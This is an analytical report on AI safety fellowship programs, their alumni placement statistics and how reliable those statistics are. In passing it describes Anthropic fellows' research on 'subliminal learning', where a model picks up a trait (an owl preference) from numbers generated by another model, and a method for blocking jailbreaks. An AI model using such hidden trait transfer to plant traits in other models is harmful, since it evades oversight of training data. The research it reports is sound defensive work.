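Some programs list where their graduates went but not how many went to each place. In its call for the summer 2026 cohort, Pivotal Research reported 129 alumni from seven cohorts. It said some had gone to the UK's AI Security Institute, GovAI, SaferAI, IAPS, the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's fellowship, Timaeus, DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, and others had started PhDs at Oxford, Stanford, EPFL and the Max Planck institutes.

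The list shows that Pivotal's graduates can get into government, companies, nonprofits and universities, but not how often they do. It would be accurate even if only one graduate had gone to each of the nine destinations, and those nine people would be 7% of the alumni.

Pivotal's fellows rated the program 8.8 out of 10, but Pivotal warns that such scores are easy to manipulate and don't measure the value of the research. The same caution applies to the 9.4 average rating that MATS put beside its employment figures in both of its calls.

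### Organizations that alumni founded

MATS also says in its Winter 2026 call that 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that are still active. It names Apollo Research, Atla AI, Timaeus, Leap Labs, Theorem Labs and Workshop Labs among them. With about 300 alumni, that would be about 30 people but probably fewer organizations, since two alumni who start one together both count.

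As with the 80%, the call doesn't explain how the figure was calculated, and the wording later became looser. The Summer 2026 call says that around 10% of alumni "have co-founded" AI safety start-ups, without saying that the start-ups are active, so a founder whose company had closed could still count. That call also adds Simplex to the examples and leaves out Atla AI.

This claim is easier to check than the 80%, because the names of organizations and their founders are public. Apollo Research is the best-known example. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, took part in the Winter 2022–23 program under Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Hobbhahn had already studied for a PhD in machine learning and done independent alignment research, but has said Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

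A founder counts as a single placement but can create jobs for many others. ARENA alumni have taken engineering jobs at Apollo, and Pivotal names Timaeus as a destination for its fellows. Hobbhahn also mentors at MATS and gave careers talks during ARENA's first two runs in 2026. A few successful founders can therefore affect the placement figures of several programs, including ones they never attended.

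These organizations also give graduates an alternative to working at a frontier lab, which is useful if the labs have too few safety jobs or if a graduate wants to test a company's models without being its employee. Pivotal names PRISM Evals, Catalyze Impact and Moirai as organizations its alumni have started. MATS has begun to recruit people to start organizations. It opened a track in founding and field-building for its Autumn 2026 program, and it now describes its work as training "the next generation of AI safety researchers and founders".

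## Fellowships run by AI companies and how many fellows they hire

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier lab that publishes a hiring rate for its fellows. On its current program page, it reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. Anthropic knows which fellows it hired, so this figure doesn't have the missing answers that an alumni survey would. But the company doesn't publish the counts behind the percentage, and it has changed what it measures more than once.

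### From a small pilot to more than 200 fellows

Anthropic planned to start its Fellows Program with a pilot cohort of 10 to 15 people in March 2025. The forum version of the first announcement, *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program*, lists a stipend of $2,100 a week, weekly research meetings with Anthropic staff, and a shared budget of about $10,000 per fellow per month for compute and other research costs. Anthropic wanted every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. It had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and the pilot turned this practice into a program that anyone could apply to.

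Anthropic initially offered its second cohort two-month fellowships, with a four-month extension for fellows whose collaboration was going well. It has since made all fellowships four months long. The last column of the table gives the hiring figure Anthropic advertised when it recruited each cohort.

| Start | Length | Weekly stipend | Research budget per fellow per month | Advertised hiring figure |
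|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 6 months | $2,100 | About $10,000 | None |
| October 2025 | 2 months, then up to 4 more | $2,100 | About $15,000 | None |
| May and July 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 | About $15,000 | Over 40% received an offer |
| Late September 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 | About $15,000 | 25–50% received an offer |
| January 2027 | 4 months | $4,615 (economics and policy track) | About $15,000 (safety program) | Over 35% joined for safety work |

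Anthropic's four-month fellowship pays $3,850 a week, or about $65,000 in total. The research budget can add as much as $60,000, so a fellow can cost the company roughly $125,000 before benefits and mentors' time.

Anthropic hasn't published the size of any cohort after the pilot. If the pilot had 15 people and the table's five start dates before 2027 were the only ones, the four later cohorts averaged at least 46 people. If the total of 200 leaves out the September 2026 group, the other three averaged at least 62. Larkin cites a May 2026 forum post that put the acceptance rate near 1.6% on more than 2,000 applications, which would be a little over 30 offers. That is plausible for one cohort, but the figure is second-hand and Larkin doesn't say which cohort it describes.

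In the pilot, Anthropic limited fellows to open-source models and public interfaces. It no longer limits them entirely to these, but fellows must still aim for public work. One group of fellows studied "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. For example, a model with a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers develops the same preference. The effect occurs only when both models have the same base model. Another project produced an open-source tool for tracing a model's internal steps before it answers.

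Public work can also be useful to the company. One fellow developed a method that uses only a few examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Anthropic says the method became a key component of its models' safeguards.

### What the hiring rate means in people

Anthropic first announced the share of fellows it hired on 11 December 2025. According to Blockchain News' *Anthropic Expands AI Fellowship*, the company posted that 40% of the first cohort had joined Anthropic full-time and 80% had published their work as papers. In a job-board copy of the program page from around that time, the hiring figure is "over 40%" and refers to fellows who joined Anthropic to work on AI safety.

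The postings for later cohorts give figures for offers instead of hires. Anthropic wrote in its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts that over 40% of previous fellows had received a full-time offer. By mid-May 2026, Business Today was reporting a range of 25% to 50%, which also appears in Anthropic's posting for the September cohort. The range probably gives the rates for the lowest and highest cohorts. The current figure of over 35% counts people who joined. If it covers the same cohorts as the range, at least 70% of the fellows who received offers accepted them.

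The rate has fallen, but the number of hires has almost certainly risen. If the first cohort had 15 fellows, a rate of 40% means 6 hires:

15 × 0.40 = 6

200 × 0.35 = 70

With a rate five points lower, the larger program would have supplied more than ten times as many employees.

Seventy is probably too high, because the 200 includes everyone who has participated, while the 35% covers only past cohorts. Fellows who started in July or September 2026 were still in the program in early October. Anthropic also says that over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship. If that means 65% of the 200, about 130 people had published, and most of them had presumably finished the program. Thirty-five percent of 130 is about 45, so a reasonable estimate is 45 to 70 hires. The true number could be lower or higher, since Anthropic may have calculated the 65% from past cohorts only, and all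 three of its figures are minimums.

The fall from 40% to 35% is weak evidence of a change in a fellow's chances of being hired, because one more or one fewer hire in a cohort of 15 changes the rate by almost seven points. Some recent fellows may also have accepted jobs they had not yet started. The publication rate fell from 80% in the first cohort to a little over 65% overall, but the later figure may include people whose papers are still in progress.

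The hiring rate covers only full-time safety work at Anthropic. It excludes any fellow who went to Redwood Research or the UK's AI Security Institute, or who joined an Anthropic product team. The company says it has supported "many more fellows" into full-time safety work elsewhere. This could mean that more fellows went to other organizations than to Anthropic, in which case over 70% of past fellows would be in safety jobs, but it could also just mean a good number of additional people. Anthropic doesn't say how many fellows went elsewhere, who employed them, or how long the people it hired have stayed.

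### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship in April 2026. The pilot runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. According to OpenAI (2026), fellows work with the company's mentors on topics such as safety evaluation, robustness, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. They must produce a substantial piece of research, which can be a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

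OpenAI's fellowship resembles Anthropic's. Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley, where many Anthropic fellows work. They get a monthly stipend, compute support and API credits, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* describes them as external researchers doing independent work. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of places or the size of the stipend, and it doesn't mention jobs at the company. The first fellows finish in February 2027, so there is no hiring rate yet.

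The Astra fellowship's listed mentors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Constellation, which runs Astra, notes that these researchers take part through their companies' fellowships. Counting fellows by mentor could therefore count the same person twice, once under Astra and once under a company.

Google DeepMind does not appear to run a comparable program, though its researchers mentor at MATS. It has instead supported safety research through grants. In June 2026 it joined Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA in a funding call of up to $10 million for research on the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. The call is open to researchers worldwide, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026).

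Google DeepMind pays for fellowships at universities. The company's *We work to make AI more accessible to the next generation* lists postdoctoral posts at seven British universities for people with PhDs in machine learning, statistics and related fields. The Wellcome Sanger Institute has announced another, for research in genomics. These are academic jobs in AI and its applications, so counting them as safety placements would be a mistake.

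### Fellows who work on Claude's capabilities

Until early 2026, Anthropic's fellows did research on AI safety or security. By May, Anthropic had added three more tracks, including one in reinforcement learning. In its January 2026 posting, Anthropic sought people motivated by "reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". In the posting for the reinforcement learning track, it looks for people who want AI to be safe and beneficial, and describes the whole program's purpose as fostering "AI research and engineering talent".

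Some projects on that track are meant to make Claude, Anthropic's model, more capable. Fellows can build reinforcement learning environments, which are scored tasks that a model practices on during training. Anthropic suggests environments that improve Claude in the fellow's own field, as well as environments for safety-related tasks, so some fellows on the track could work on capabilities and others on safety.

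Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Constellation supports the fellows who work on safety and security, while Anthropic directly supports those with "capabilities-focused" projects. The company said it was working to separate the two sets of applications, which at the time went through one portal. In September 2026, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice to engineering students, still presented all five tracks as one program.

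Anthropic has also set up fellowships outside this program. The STEM Fellows are scientists and engineers with PhDs, and the Conceptual Reasoning Fellows come from philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. Both groups will work at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters from January to May 2027 on fixed-term contracts worth $100,000 to $167,000, according to Business Today. Safety fellows are paid $3,850 a week, which over four months comes to at most about two thirds as much.

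The STEM fellows look for long, open-ended scientific problems that Claude fails to solve, then build datasets, simulations and tests around them. More than 20 people took part in a pilot earlier in 2026, and their datasets and evaluation methods now inform Claude's training. Anthropic's posting for the pilot asked fellows to "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities", and the company gave them access to internal evaluation tools. The Conceptual Reasoning fellows will build tests and training environments for questions with no single checkable answer, such as a philosophical case or the costs and benefits of a regulation. NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law* reports that applicants to this track must already use Claude and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in their daily work.

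Claude Corps fellows, who do no AI research, will soon be the largest group of Anthropic fellows. The program places early-career people in nonprofits such as food banks and legal aid groups for 12 months, on a salary of $85,000, according to Anthropic's *Claude Corps*. Anthropic plans to have 1,000 of these fellows, with about 100 starting in October 2026, 300 in March 2027 and 600 in August 2027, according to its *Prospective Fellows*.

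A fellowship should count as safety training if the fellow's project is mainly meant to reduce risks from AI. The table applies this test to the work Anthropic advertises.

| Anthropic fellowship | Main work | Safety training? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety | Oversight, control, interpretability, model organisms, AI welfare | Yes |
| AI Security | Finding vulnerabilities, studying AI-enabled attacks | Yes |
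| Economics and policy | AI's effects on work and society, governance, warning signs of AI risks | Some projects |
| Reinforcement learning | Training environments, algorithms, data quality | Some projects |
| Machine learning systems | Engineering for large-scale training and evaluation | Generally no |
| STEM and Conceptual Reasoning | Tests and training material that improve Claude's reasoning | No |
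| Claude Corps | Helping nonprofits use Claude | No |

Some positions are hard to classify. A STEM fellow who tests whether Claude can recognize its own blind spots may produce something useful for safety. Larkin also lists an Anthropic Residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and how to classify it would depend on what each resident does.

Counting safety and capabilities fellows together can make a placement rate too low or too high. Suppose Anthropic has 60 safety fellows and hires 21 of them for safety work, and has 40 capabilities fellows and hires 20 of them for capabilities work. The placement rate for safety fellows is 35%. Dividing the 21 safety hires by all 100 fellows gives 21%, which would look like a sharp drop in hiring. Dividing all 41 hires by all 100 fellows gives 41%, which would look like a rise and would count 20 capabilities engineers as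 safety graduates.

This mixing has probably had little effect on Anthropic's published 35% so far, since the first reinforcement learning fellows started in July 2026 at the earliest. For the same reason, the offer rate of 25% to 50% in the reinforcement learning posting comes from earlier safety cohorts, so applicants to that track can learn little from it about their own chances.

### Training for the field or a long job interview

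The Anthropic Fellows Program works like a long job interview in several ways. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that outside collaborations had given its teams "substantial evidence that someone might be a good hire". At that time, it decided after two months whether to keep each fellow for another four. In the program's first announcement, Anthropic sought people who were excited to do safety research after the fellowship. In the August 2025 and January 2026 postings, it also sought people interested in a full-time role at Anthropic.

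The strongest evidence is a September 2025 advertisement for someone to lead the program, in which Anthropic wrote that the fellowship and similar programs had recently "led to a majority of our research papers and new hires" on its Alignment Science team. The "similar programs" probably include MATS, so the fellowship's own share is unknown. Still, the team depends on such programs for most of its new hires, and the advertisement lists part of the job under "Recruiting & Talent Pipeline".

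A fellow who gets no offer has still been paid for four months and usually has a public paper to show other employers, unlike a candidate rejected after an ordinary interview. The program lead's duties include helping fellows find full-time jobs at Anthropic and at other safety organizations. Researchers who never applied can also use the program's open-source tools and published findings.

Anthropic must want more from its fellowship than a way to test job candidates, most likely research. At $125,000 per fellow and a hiring rate of 35%, it spends up to about $360,000 for each person it hires, which would be expensive for a test alone. It also tests applicants before the fellowship starts. The process for the October 2025 cohort included a 90-minute coding test, a 55-minute technical interview, a short research discussion, a five-hour project and reference checks.

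That doesn't show that Anthropic wants to train people for other organizations. Fellows work on Anthropic's research priorities, and the company gets the results whether or not it hires the fellows. A company that cared only about its own research and recruitment might design much the same program, and might also make the papers public because they help attract applicants.

Anthropic's fellowship is a recruitment route for the company. Whether it also trains many people for the rest of the field depends on what happened to the roughly 65% of past fellows whom Anthropic didn't hire. Suppose 100 fellows finish and 35 join Anthropic's safety teams. If 40 of the other 65 have safety jobs elsewhere a year later, the program has supplied more people to other employers than to Anthropic. If only 10 do, it mainly recruits for Anthropic, even if all 100 published papers.

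Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing, for each cohort and track, how many fellows finished, how many received and accepted offers, and where the others were working a year later. The offer numbers would distinguish fellows who turned Anthropic down, for example to join a nonprofit, from those Anthropic rejected. Comparing cohort sizes with the number of open jobs would also help, because a company that uses fellowships mainly to fill vacancies would probably shrink them when it stops hiring, while one that wants to train the field would have a reason to continue them.

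## Career profiles collected across nine programs

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 current and former fellows from nine programs. Clay found people who had listed one of the fellowships on LinkedIn and reviewed their profiles by hand. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* calls this the largest alumni dataset in the field.

Four of the programs are MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. The other five are the Talos Network, which prepares people for AI policy work in Europe; Apart, which supports remote research teams; PIBBSS, for researchers who have a PhD or are close to one; Tarbell, for journalists who cover AI; and IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Clay chose "late-stage" fellowships, which could lead directly to a job, and admits that the selection was somewhat arbitrary. The selection leaves out the Anthropic Fellows Program, so the dataset probably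 has fewer people at frontier labs than a full list of fellowships would.

Clay built the dataset during a summer project, almost certainly in 2025, so the profiles predate most of the growth in 2026. The post probably dates from January 2026. The evaluator's audit gives January 2024, but a reader of the post compared its 218 MATS profiles with the total of 446 fellows in MATS's call for Summer 2026. Clay shares the raw data only on request because it contains personal information.

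### How many fellows do another fellowship

Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the fellowship that put them in the dataset and 72 did one afterwards, so 13 must have done both.

| Program | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
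| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 21.2% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 25.8% | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| All | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

The clearest difference is between ERA, where 17 of 84 fellows went on to another fellowship, and MATS, where 15 of 218 did. With samples of that size, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The Tarbell and IAPS percentages are much less reliable, since one person changes them by five to eight percentage points.

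Clay also counted how many people had moved directly between each pair of programs, in either direction. The largest counts were 13 people between MATS and SPAR and 13 between GovAI and ERA. Nine people had moved between MATS and AI Safety Camp, a long-running part-time research program, and nine between GovAI and IAPS. Seven had moved between MATS and ARENA, and seven between GovAI and Talos. The GovAI counts are proportionally larger, because the dataset has only about half as many GovAI fellows as MATS fellows.

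MATS and GovAI are the two largest groups, but they are not among the ten most strongly linked pairs. People in technical and governance careers seem to go through largely separate sets of programs.

Few profiles show the full sequence from an upskilling program to a fellowship. Only 33 of the 218 MATS fellows listed any earlier fellowship, and even if all seven people linked to ARENA took it first, they would be about 3% of the MATS group. The true share is probably higher because, as Clay warns, people are less likely to mention junior programs on LinkedIn once they have a more competitive one to list. Still, most MATS fellows appear to have come from outside the fellowship system.

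The table and the links are inconsistent. Clay lists nine links between GovAI and IAPS, but only four of the 12 people in the IAPS row had done any other fellowship. At least five of the linked people must therefore be missing from that row, perhaps because Clay found them through GovAI and never added them to the IAPS group. Such omissions may make the rates for small programs quite inaccurate.

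The figures for later fellowships are also somewhat low because the dataset includes people who were still in a program. For example, if half of MATS's 98 Summer 2025 fellows were among the 218 MATS profiles, only 169 of the people profiled had finished. The 15 who went on to another fellowship would then be 9% of those who had finished, instead of 7% of everyone profiled.

### Too few jobs or a longer training period

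Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another program at about the same level. If there are too few jobs, graduates may take a second fellowship because it pays them while they keep looking. Learning a new field may also take more than three months, in which case a second fellowship continues the training. One reader of Clay's post took this view and described a fellowship as funding and mentorship for a career change, which some people need for three months and others for six.

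Program length explains much of the difference between ERA and MATS. In 2023, ERA described its fellowship as an eight-week summer program for junior researchers. About three quarters of MATS fellows continue into MATS's own extension, which Clay presumably didn't count as another fellowship. If the extension counted, MATS would have the highest rate in the table. An ERA fellow who then spends three months at GovAI trains for about five months in all, compared with nearly nine for a MATS fellow who completes even a six-month extension.

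Fellows from programs with a junior reputation also tend to do another fellowship more often. One former applicant who commented on the post saw MATS and GovAI as more senior than Pivotal, ERA and Talos. Between 15% and 20% of fellows from those last three programs went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% to 10% from MATS and GovAI. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programs by how prepared an applicant should be, with MATS, PIBBSS and IAPS in the top group and SPAR one step below. It calls its grid, which was filled in using Claude, "somewhat vibes based", but all three top programs have low rates of later fellowships.

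A job shortage could also produce this pattern. Employers with few openings would hire the most experienced candidates first, leaving graduates of junior programs to look for another stipend. One commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* argues that better training can't solve the problem, because there are few senior jobs to train people for and too little money to create more.

Individual careers don't always look like progress. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, the report on the 2024 alumni survey, includes one graduate who was working on a project at AI Safety Camp and had just finished an introductory fellowship on s-risks (risks of suffering on a very large scale). This is a move from a selective program back toward introductory ones, and it may reflect a shortage of jobs or just an interest in a new subject.

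Experienced professionals can also find it hard to move into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals who were seriously trying to enter the field, and with seven leaders of organizations and talent specialists. Many of the professionals had decades of experience close to hiring and management. They had changed careers before, so they probably didn't lack general skills. They may have struggled because AI safety takes a long time to learn or because few organizations had senior posts to offer, but it is hard to tell which from the interviews.

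A second fellowship is hard to get, so many graduates without work would apply for one and be rejected. They would appear in Clay's data as people who did only one fellowship, so the low overall rate of repeat fellowships isn't evidence that jobs are plentiful.

Sorting Clay's profiles by date could better test why people do repeat fellowships. If a lack of jobs is the main cause, the rate should rise in years when graduates outnumber openings, and people should often move between programs of similar seniority. If the main cause is longer training, people should mostly move to more senior programs and then find work. The published links between programs can't distinguish these patterns because they combine moves in both directions. Employers' records would also help. The audit suggests checking how long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise them, and reports no known public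 test of this.

For now, longer training better explains the gap between ERA and MATS. It is unclear how many of the 72 people who did a later fellowship would have taken a job if they had found one.

### The share still in AI safety

Clay estimated that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay calls these estimates directional and made them quickly, using AI tools to extract information and personal judgment to decide what counted as AI safety. When a surprised reader asked for the definition, Clay replied that there was no formal one and that the classification had involved some "eyeballing".

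Clay defended the figure by noting that MATS reports a similar share for its own alumni. But MATS fellows make up a third of the dataset, so the two figures partly describe the same people. Comparing MATS with the other eight programs would be a better test, but Clay did not publish a separate rate for them.

Because Clay didn't need anyone to reply, the dataset can include people who would ignore a program's survey. It misses anyone who never listed the fellowship on LinkedIn or later removed it. Clay estimates that the dataset covers between a third and a half of all alumni. The 218 MATS profiles are 49% of the 446 fellows MATS counts, and the 67 Pivotal profiles are 52% of the 129 alumni Pivotal has reported. According to the audit, Talos has cited a total of 83 alumni, which would put the dataset's coverage of Talos at 75%. These totals come from different dates, so the percentages are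 rough.

As with the surveys, the missing people are probably less likely to work in AI safety, since someone who has gone back to ordinary software engineering has little reason to keep a safety fellowship on their profile. A few senior researchers may also remove it, for example to avoid messages from strangers, but this is probably rarer. If the profiles cover half of all alumni and half of the missing people still work in the field, the overall share is:

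0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.65

If coverage is only a third, the share falls to 60%. These examples assume that Clay classified the people in the dataset correctly. A looser definition of AI safety work would lower the share further.

Including people still in a fellowship causes a smaller error. If 65 of the 647 were current participants and Clay counted all of them as working in AI safety, leaving them out would reduce the rate from 80% to about 78%.

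Searching for each name on a program's full participant list would be better than searching LinkedIn for "MATS". The keyword search only finds people who still mention MATS, so it misses those who left the field and dropped the fellowship from their profile.

### The 4.5% at frontier labs

A reader asked Clay what proportion of the fellows worked for frontier labs, which labs they worked for, and how many worked on capabilities. Clay's estimate from the summer was 4.5%, or around 30 people. This excluded anyone explicitly on a lab's safety team, such as Anthropic's alignment team, so it is not the share of fellows who joined frontier labs.

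Clay hasn't published the number of safety staff at labs, but the other figures limit how many there could be. If 80% of the 647 people worked in AI safety, that is about 518 people. Most of them worked at nonprofits, which leaves fewer than 259 for labs, other companies, governments and universities combined. Even if all of those worked on lab safety teams, adding the other 30 lab employees would bring the total to about 289. The share of the dataset at frontier labs could therefore be from 4.5% to about 45%, though the top of that range is very unlikely because it would leave no one in a safety job at a university, a government or a smaller company.

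The 30 may work on security, policy or recruitment rather than capabilities research. LinkedIn profiles often don't show which, because labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI call many of their researchers and engineers "Member of Technical Staff", a title that doesn't name a team. Alumni's own descriptions of their jobs can also leave the distinction unclear, as some did in the 2024 MATS survey.

The distinction also affects the 80% figure. If Clay counted all 30 as having left AI safety, they would be nearly a quarter of the roughly 130 people outside the field. If Clay counted some as still in it, perhaps because they did security work, the two groups overlap. Clay offered to revisit the estimate if the details mattered, and the reader replied by asking for a breakdown by company and by whether the job was in safety.

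Profiles can also be out of date. A fellow who left a nonprofit for a lab in June may not update LinkedIn until autumn, and some people rarely update it. Clay did not report checking the profiles against company websites or recent papers. But profiles usually give the dates of each job, which most alumni surveys don't publish. Clay has suggested a project that would use those dates to calculate how many fellows were still in AI safety one, two or three years after finishing.

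### Later counts

No later public dataset appears to group alumni by both company and role. The unsigned analysis of MATS's 2025 survey has unreliable numbers and doesn't separate safety staff at frontier labs from other employees.

The closest later count comes from Kairos, which runs SPAR and supports university AI safety groups. In its announcement of a $50 million grant, Kairos (2026) reported that about 80 people had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programs. An AI agent searched for past participants, and staff then checked each match and judged whether the employer was focused enough on safety. This method is more careful than Clay's classification, and Kairos calls the number conservative. But Kairos doesn't name the employers or say how many people the agent searched for, so readers can't calculate a placement rate. The number of people searched for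 must be large, since SPAR alone expected to accept well over 500 people in its latest round.

Kairos is also building Talent Commons, a database in which programs and employers can share information about participants and applicants. Several organizations in the United States are testing it. Kairos mainly intends it for finding candidates, but hopes it can also be used to track the effects of training programs. If many programs join, they could use it to trace a person's path from SPAR to MATS to a job without counting them three times. However, participants can opt out, and those who leave the field may have the least reason to stay in the database. To measure how many fellows go to labs, the programs would need to record each person's team as well as their employer.

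## Public records of alumni in government and universities

Surveys and career profiles show little about jobs in government and universities. MATS's 2024 survey didn't sort alumni by employer, and Clay gave no separate shares for governments and universities. The numbers would be small anyway. If 5% of MATS's 72 respondents had worked for a government, that would be about four people. Programs' alumni lists and annual reports name some alumni in government and universities, or their employers, though the programs choose whom to include.

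### Fellowships that include a government job

Some policy fellowships put people in a government office from the start. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, runs one for experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, who work full-time for up to two years in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. The host directs their work, and Horizon pays them. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reprints Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, fellows first take a part-time remote course on how the federal government works, then approach possible hosts with Horizon's help, and nearly 100% find one.

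That rate can't be compared with the share of MATS or GovAI alumni who find jobs. A congressional office that takes a Horizon fellow gets a full-time worker whose salary someone else pays, so it has much less reason to say no than an ordinary employer does.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows in full-time positions at government offices and think tanks by early 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. At least 15 Horizon fellows have worked in Congress, nine in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, which also mentions fellows at the Department of Defense, the Department of Commerce and the White House.

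Critics worry that donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gain influence by paying people who work on policy. Horizon replied that its fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals and that it does not screen applicants for ideology.

A better measure of placement is what fellows do once Horizon stops paying them. In an advertisement for its 2026 cohort, Horizon wrote that 100% of alumni had gone on to full-time policy and public service positions or to graduate programs. Its call for the 2027 cohort didn't mention graduate programs and said that over 90% had moved into full-time roles in policy and government. Both figures can be right if up to a tenth of alumni went back to university. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors written when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, reported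 that everyone who had finished was still in policy or public service, but considered it too early to judge the effect on careers. Think tank jobs presumably count as policy work in all three figures, so the share of alumni employed by the government is unknown.

TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, reports later jobs in more detail. Its fellows' backgrounds range from defense technology to climate resilience, so it isn't an AI safety program. *Where They're Serving* announced 15 fellows in House and Senate offices for 2026. For the previous cohort, *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) lists fellows who became congressional staff, with each person's office, title and subjects. At least five did, including one who now works on export controls for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. These staff jobs are stronger evidence than the original placements because anyone can check them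 and the offices chose to keep the fellows.

### Research fellows who join governments later

Fellows at GovAI, IAPS, ERA and Pivotal do research during the program, and any government job comes afterwards. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which has the clearest figure for such a program, reports that about 60% of alumni were in longer-term AI governance roles a year after their fellowship ended. Most of the others were in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including other kinds of AI safety work.

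GovAI measured everyone at the same point, so its 60% figure is easier to interpret than most alumni figures. But GovAI doesn't say how many alumni the figure covers. Governance roles also include jobs at companies. GovAI's 2025 graduates went to Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as to think tanks and the UK's AI Security Institute, so the share in government must be well below 60%, though it is unclear how far below.

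The number of fellows in 2025 is uncertain because GovAI gives it as 74 in one place and 81 in another. The higher number fits better with the growth rates in the same report. GovAI received 18,000 applications that year, so by either count it accepted fewer than one in 200.

GovAI has also seconded staff, sometimes part-time, to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. These staff gain government experience but keep their jobs at GovAI, so the posts are closer to Horizon's placements than to permanent government jobs. GovAI supported 15 Research Scholars in 2025, and those who left that year went to the AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank) and Microsoft.

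GovAI's *U.S. AI Policy Program* admits people who already work in the executive and legislative branches, including military personnel, so it would be wrong to count its graduates as government placements. To list the course on a résumé, participants must attend 9 of its 12 sessions, write a memo or op-ed, and pass an interview-based exam. Few other AI safety courses end with a formal test.

Other policy programs also recruit from governments. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* include Calvin Duff, who spent a decade in the British Foreign Office and then did a GovAI fellowship. Craig Jolley, one of IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows*, had worked at the American aid agency USAID. At least four of the 24 people ERA lists as Summer 2026 fellows had worked for a government or central bank, including a former adviser to the Spanish prime minister's office. If one of these fellows returns to public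 service, the program could report a government placement even though the fellow had worked in government before.

There is less evidence about Talos. Two of ERA's Summer 2026 fellows are current or former Talos fellows, but that doesn't show how many Talos graduates work for European governments.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that appears most often in these programs' alumni lists. AISI describes itself in a job advertisement as the world's largest and best-funded team working to understand the risks of advanced AI, with direct lines to the prime minister's office. Its work overlaps with what technical programs teach. For example, ARENA participants learn to use Inspect, a software library AISI developed for evaluating language models.

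ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists Alexander Davies, Jai Patel and Tom Reed at AISI. GovAI reports that both fellows and Research Scholars have gone there, and ARENA, MATS and Pivotal Research also list it as a destination. More than one program may count the same person. For instance, GovAI's annual report includes a Tom Reed among its new Research Scholars, and he may be the person on ERA's list.

Contact with AISI researchers may well lead to jobs, but it isn't a placement in itself. An Oxford undergraduate in ERA's Summer 2026 fellowship is studying model misbehavior with two AISI researchers, and an AISI researcher spoke to the ARENA class in June 2026.

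AISI hires graduates of several programs, but it is harder to say what share of its technical staff they make up. It also recruits from elsewhere in government. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and had held government roles since 2007.

ERA names one alumnus at the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It lists nobody at the European Commission's AI Office, and GovAI's report lists no EU institution among its graduates' new employers. Both programs are based in England, so this may reflect where their fellows want to live more than European hiring. GovAI has affected EU policy through its own staff, whom placement counts don't include. Markus Anderljung, for example, served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for advanced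 AI models.

### Successes, omissions and old entries

The table shows what the programs and the Washington Examiner report about government jobs. The people counted for Horizon and in TechCongress's 2026 cohort were in government as part of their fellowship, while the others took their jobs afterwards.

| Program | Fellows | Government jobs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | More than 80 since 2022 | 15 in Congress, others in agencies and the White House |
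| TechCongress, 2026 | 15 | 15 in Congress |
| TechCongress, 2025 | | At least 5 hired as congressional staff |
| GovAI, 2025 | 74 or 81 | AISI and the US Senate named, no numbers |
| ERA, all years | More than 200 | 3 at AISI, 1 at the US institute |
| Pivotal, seven cohorts | 129 | AISI named, no number |

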